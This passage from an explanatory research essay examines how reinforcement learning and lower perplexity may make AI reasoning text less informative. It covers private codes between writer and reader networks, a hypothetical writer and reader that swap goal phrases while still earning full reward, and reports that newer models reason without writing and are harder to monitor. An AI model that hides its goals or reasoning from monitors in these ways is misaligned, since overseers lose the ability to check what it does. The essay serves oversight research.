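2. Have the copied writer produce messages.
3. Train the original writer to imitate those messages, but only briefly.
4. Train the original reader to work with the updated writer.

Brief imitation favors regular patterns over odd exceptions, so the original writer should pick up improvements without picking up most of the private code. Lu and colleagues tried this in a game where one network describes an object with five properties and another reconstructs it. Their method kept words closer to their assigned meanings than the alternatives did, and it improved task performance more. One alternative mixes task training with continued practice on the original language data. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), a follow-up,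 reports that this alternative can collapse late in training and that Lu and colleagues' method leaves a model that predicts human text less well, and it combines the two methods.

### What a penalty on prose preserves

The fluency reward in the translation game was the log probability that a separate language model assigned to the English message. That model was not given the French, so the reward measured only how plausible the message was as English. As Lee and colleagues point out, a fluent sentence such as "democracy is a political system" could serve as a code for two elephants and a lion. In their experiment, the writer trained for fluency alone produced slightly more probable English than the one also rewarded for matching the photo, but its English was further from the correct translation.

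Rewarding messages that match the photo ties them to something outside the two networks. It raised the English score by about 2 points, and the researchers found no swaps like "punk" for "child" in that version. Changing the fluency model's training text from Wikipedia to photo captions raised the score by more, to 25.05, without using the photos. Some of that gain may come only from style, since BLEU rewards matching phrases.

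A KL penalty, like the ones in LangPTune and natural language autoencoders, is stricter than a fluency reward. It compares the writer with the original model given the same input, so writing about democracy in response to a picture of elephants would incur a large penalty. But the penalty protects meaning only to the extent that the original model already tended to write the truth.

Suppose a writer receives the activations of a CoinRun agent and has to produce either "collect the coin" or "reach the right-hand end". A reader must then go where that agent would have gone. The writer could learn to name the right goal every time, or it could learn to swap the two phrases while the reader learns to swap them back. Either arrangement earns full reward. The penalty for each is −ln p, where p is the probability that the original model gave to the phrase used:

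| Original model's probability for the right goal | Penalty for naming the right goal | Penalty for swapping the goals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

If the original model can't interpret the activations, as in the first row, the penalty is the same for a truthful writer and one that always states the wrong goal, because both write normal sentences. Using a reader that already understands ordinary English favors the truthful arrangement at the start of training, and is probably a better safeguard than the penalty. Matching the text to something outside the system, as the photos did, would be better still. For goals, researchers could do this by training the writer on agents whose goals they already know.

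### Reasoning trained on results

Language models that learn to reason by reinforcement learning face a similar pressure, although one model both writes and uses the text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that an early version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reasoned well but produced text that was hard to read and mixed languages, mainly English and Chinese. For the final model, the developers first collected thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, then added a reward for staying in one language.

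This reduced the problem, but *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 still mixed languages. The paper cites a report that enforcing a single language lowered performance. It also found that models did better on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese when they had to reason in Latin or Chinese script. Mixing languages may therefore help a model without being a private code. Someone who knows both languages could still follow the reasoning, whereas knowing English doesn't help a reader understand "punk".

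More recent evidence does not show that reinforcement learning inevitably makes reasoning uninformative. Researchers usually study this as monitorability, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning did not meaningfully reduce monitorability at the scale it examined. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes gains in monitorability from training that rewards correct answers but not readability.

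OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded reasoning text while training some of its models. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. An outside reviewer judged in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. OpenAI still expects that enough direct pressure on reasoning text would make it less revealing. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a Google safety report that describes this effect in a small training run.

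Training can also make the text more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes further training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the output. This training substantially restored monitorability in models that had lost it, for instance through compression. In models that had not lost it, the training improved predictions of safety-related behavior on three benchmarks. The method uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to satisfy. A bottleneck trained this way would still need to be tested with paraphrases and a different reader, because text written in a code can also be informative.

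### Doing more without writing

A language model does a limited amount of computation before each token. Writing down an intermediate result lets it build on that result in later steps. As models become able to reason further before they have to write, less of their reasoning has to appear in the text.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses two indirect measures. One is how well a model performs without writing any reasoning. The other is controllability, or how well it follows instructions about what its reasoning should contain. The study found that unwritten reasoning improves as a model's perplexity falls after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. The logarithm of perplexity is

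−(1/N) Σ ln p(tᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and p is the probability the model gave to each next token tᵢ. Lower values mean better predictions. If this link holds, unwritten reasoning is partly a by-product of the general improvement developers want, and they can't avoid it just by leaving the reasoning text out of the reward.

OpenAI has published log-perplexity for 13 of its models, measured on code from the company. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) shows that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct next token now rises by about 17% a year, compared with 2% before. The figures cover one company's models and one kind of text, so they don't establish the same acceleration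 elsewhere.

The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity do more without written reasoning. This correlation can't fully separate the effect of better prediction from the effects of other differences between models, such as architecture. For example, the post cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its activations through some of the same layers several times and so can compute for longer before writing a token.

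The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has tested AI systems and reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make them monitorable are weakening. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, math problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

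These results show what a model can do when it has to work without writing, which may differ from what it leaves out when it is free to write. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect for this reason among others, but it expects models' reasoning to become harder to monitor. According to the same news report, OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra significantly harder to monitor, and Google DeepMind found a decline in monitorability in Gemini 4 Argon.

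UK AISI had anticipated much of this. For *Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities. They concluded that oversight relies on properties that are likely to weaken unless developers act. UK AISI's summary of that work, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, counts more than twenty ways this could happen, but says existing methods largely worked well for the systems of the time. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some of these properties were weakening faster than they had expected.

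The experts disagreed about whether developers will switch to latent reasoning, which would remove the text because the model carries its intermediate steps as lists of numbers instead of words. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested whether monitors could still detect a model's reliance on a hint. In math and question answering, success depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written or latent. This is encouraging for researchers who can examine activations, but it doesn't help someone who has only the text.

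### Work that still needs notes

Written reasoning is still more informative on long tasks. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper on OpenAI's earlier study, found that longer chains of thought were typically more monitorable, and that reading them caught more than watching actions alone. UK AISI also thinks monitoring is still useful when misbehavior would require long reasoning, though it sees no sign that the overall trend will reverse by itself.

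Length also seems to limit how tightly a model can control its reasoning. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that controllability was low and fell further with longer thinking and more training after pretraining. Its November study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can raise controllability, so the effect evidently depends on the kind of training. UK AISI found that newer models were better at following instructions about how to reason, but still struggled to follow them over tens of thousands of words. It gave the models explicit instructions in its tests, and has no figures for how often models do anything similar in ordinary use.

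Notes from a long task may still leave out a goal the agent learned in training. If its context is cleared between sessions, the agent needs notes to remember which files it has changed, which approach failed and what its user asked for, but the learned goal is already in its weights.

In a strict bottleneck, the writer can pass a goal to the reader only through the text, even if the writer gets better at reasoning without writing it down. But a more capable reader might get better at guessing a goal from its surroundings, so developers would need to repeat the tests with edited goals whenever they switched to a stronger reader.
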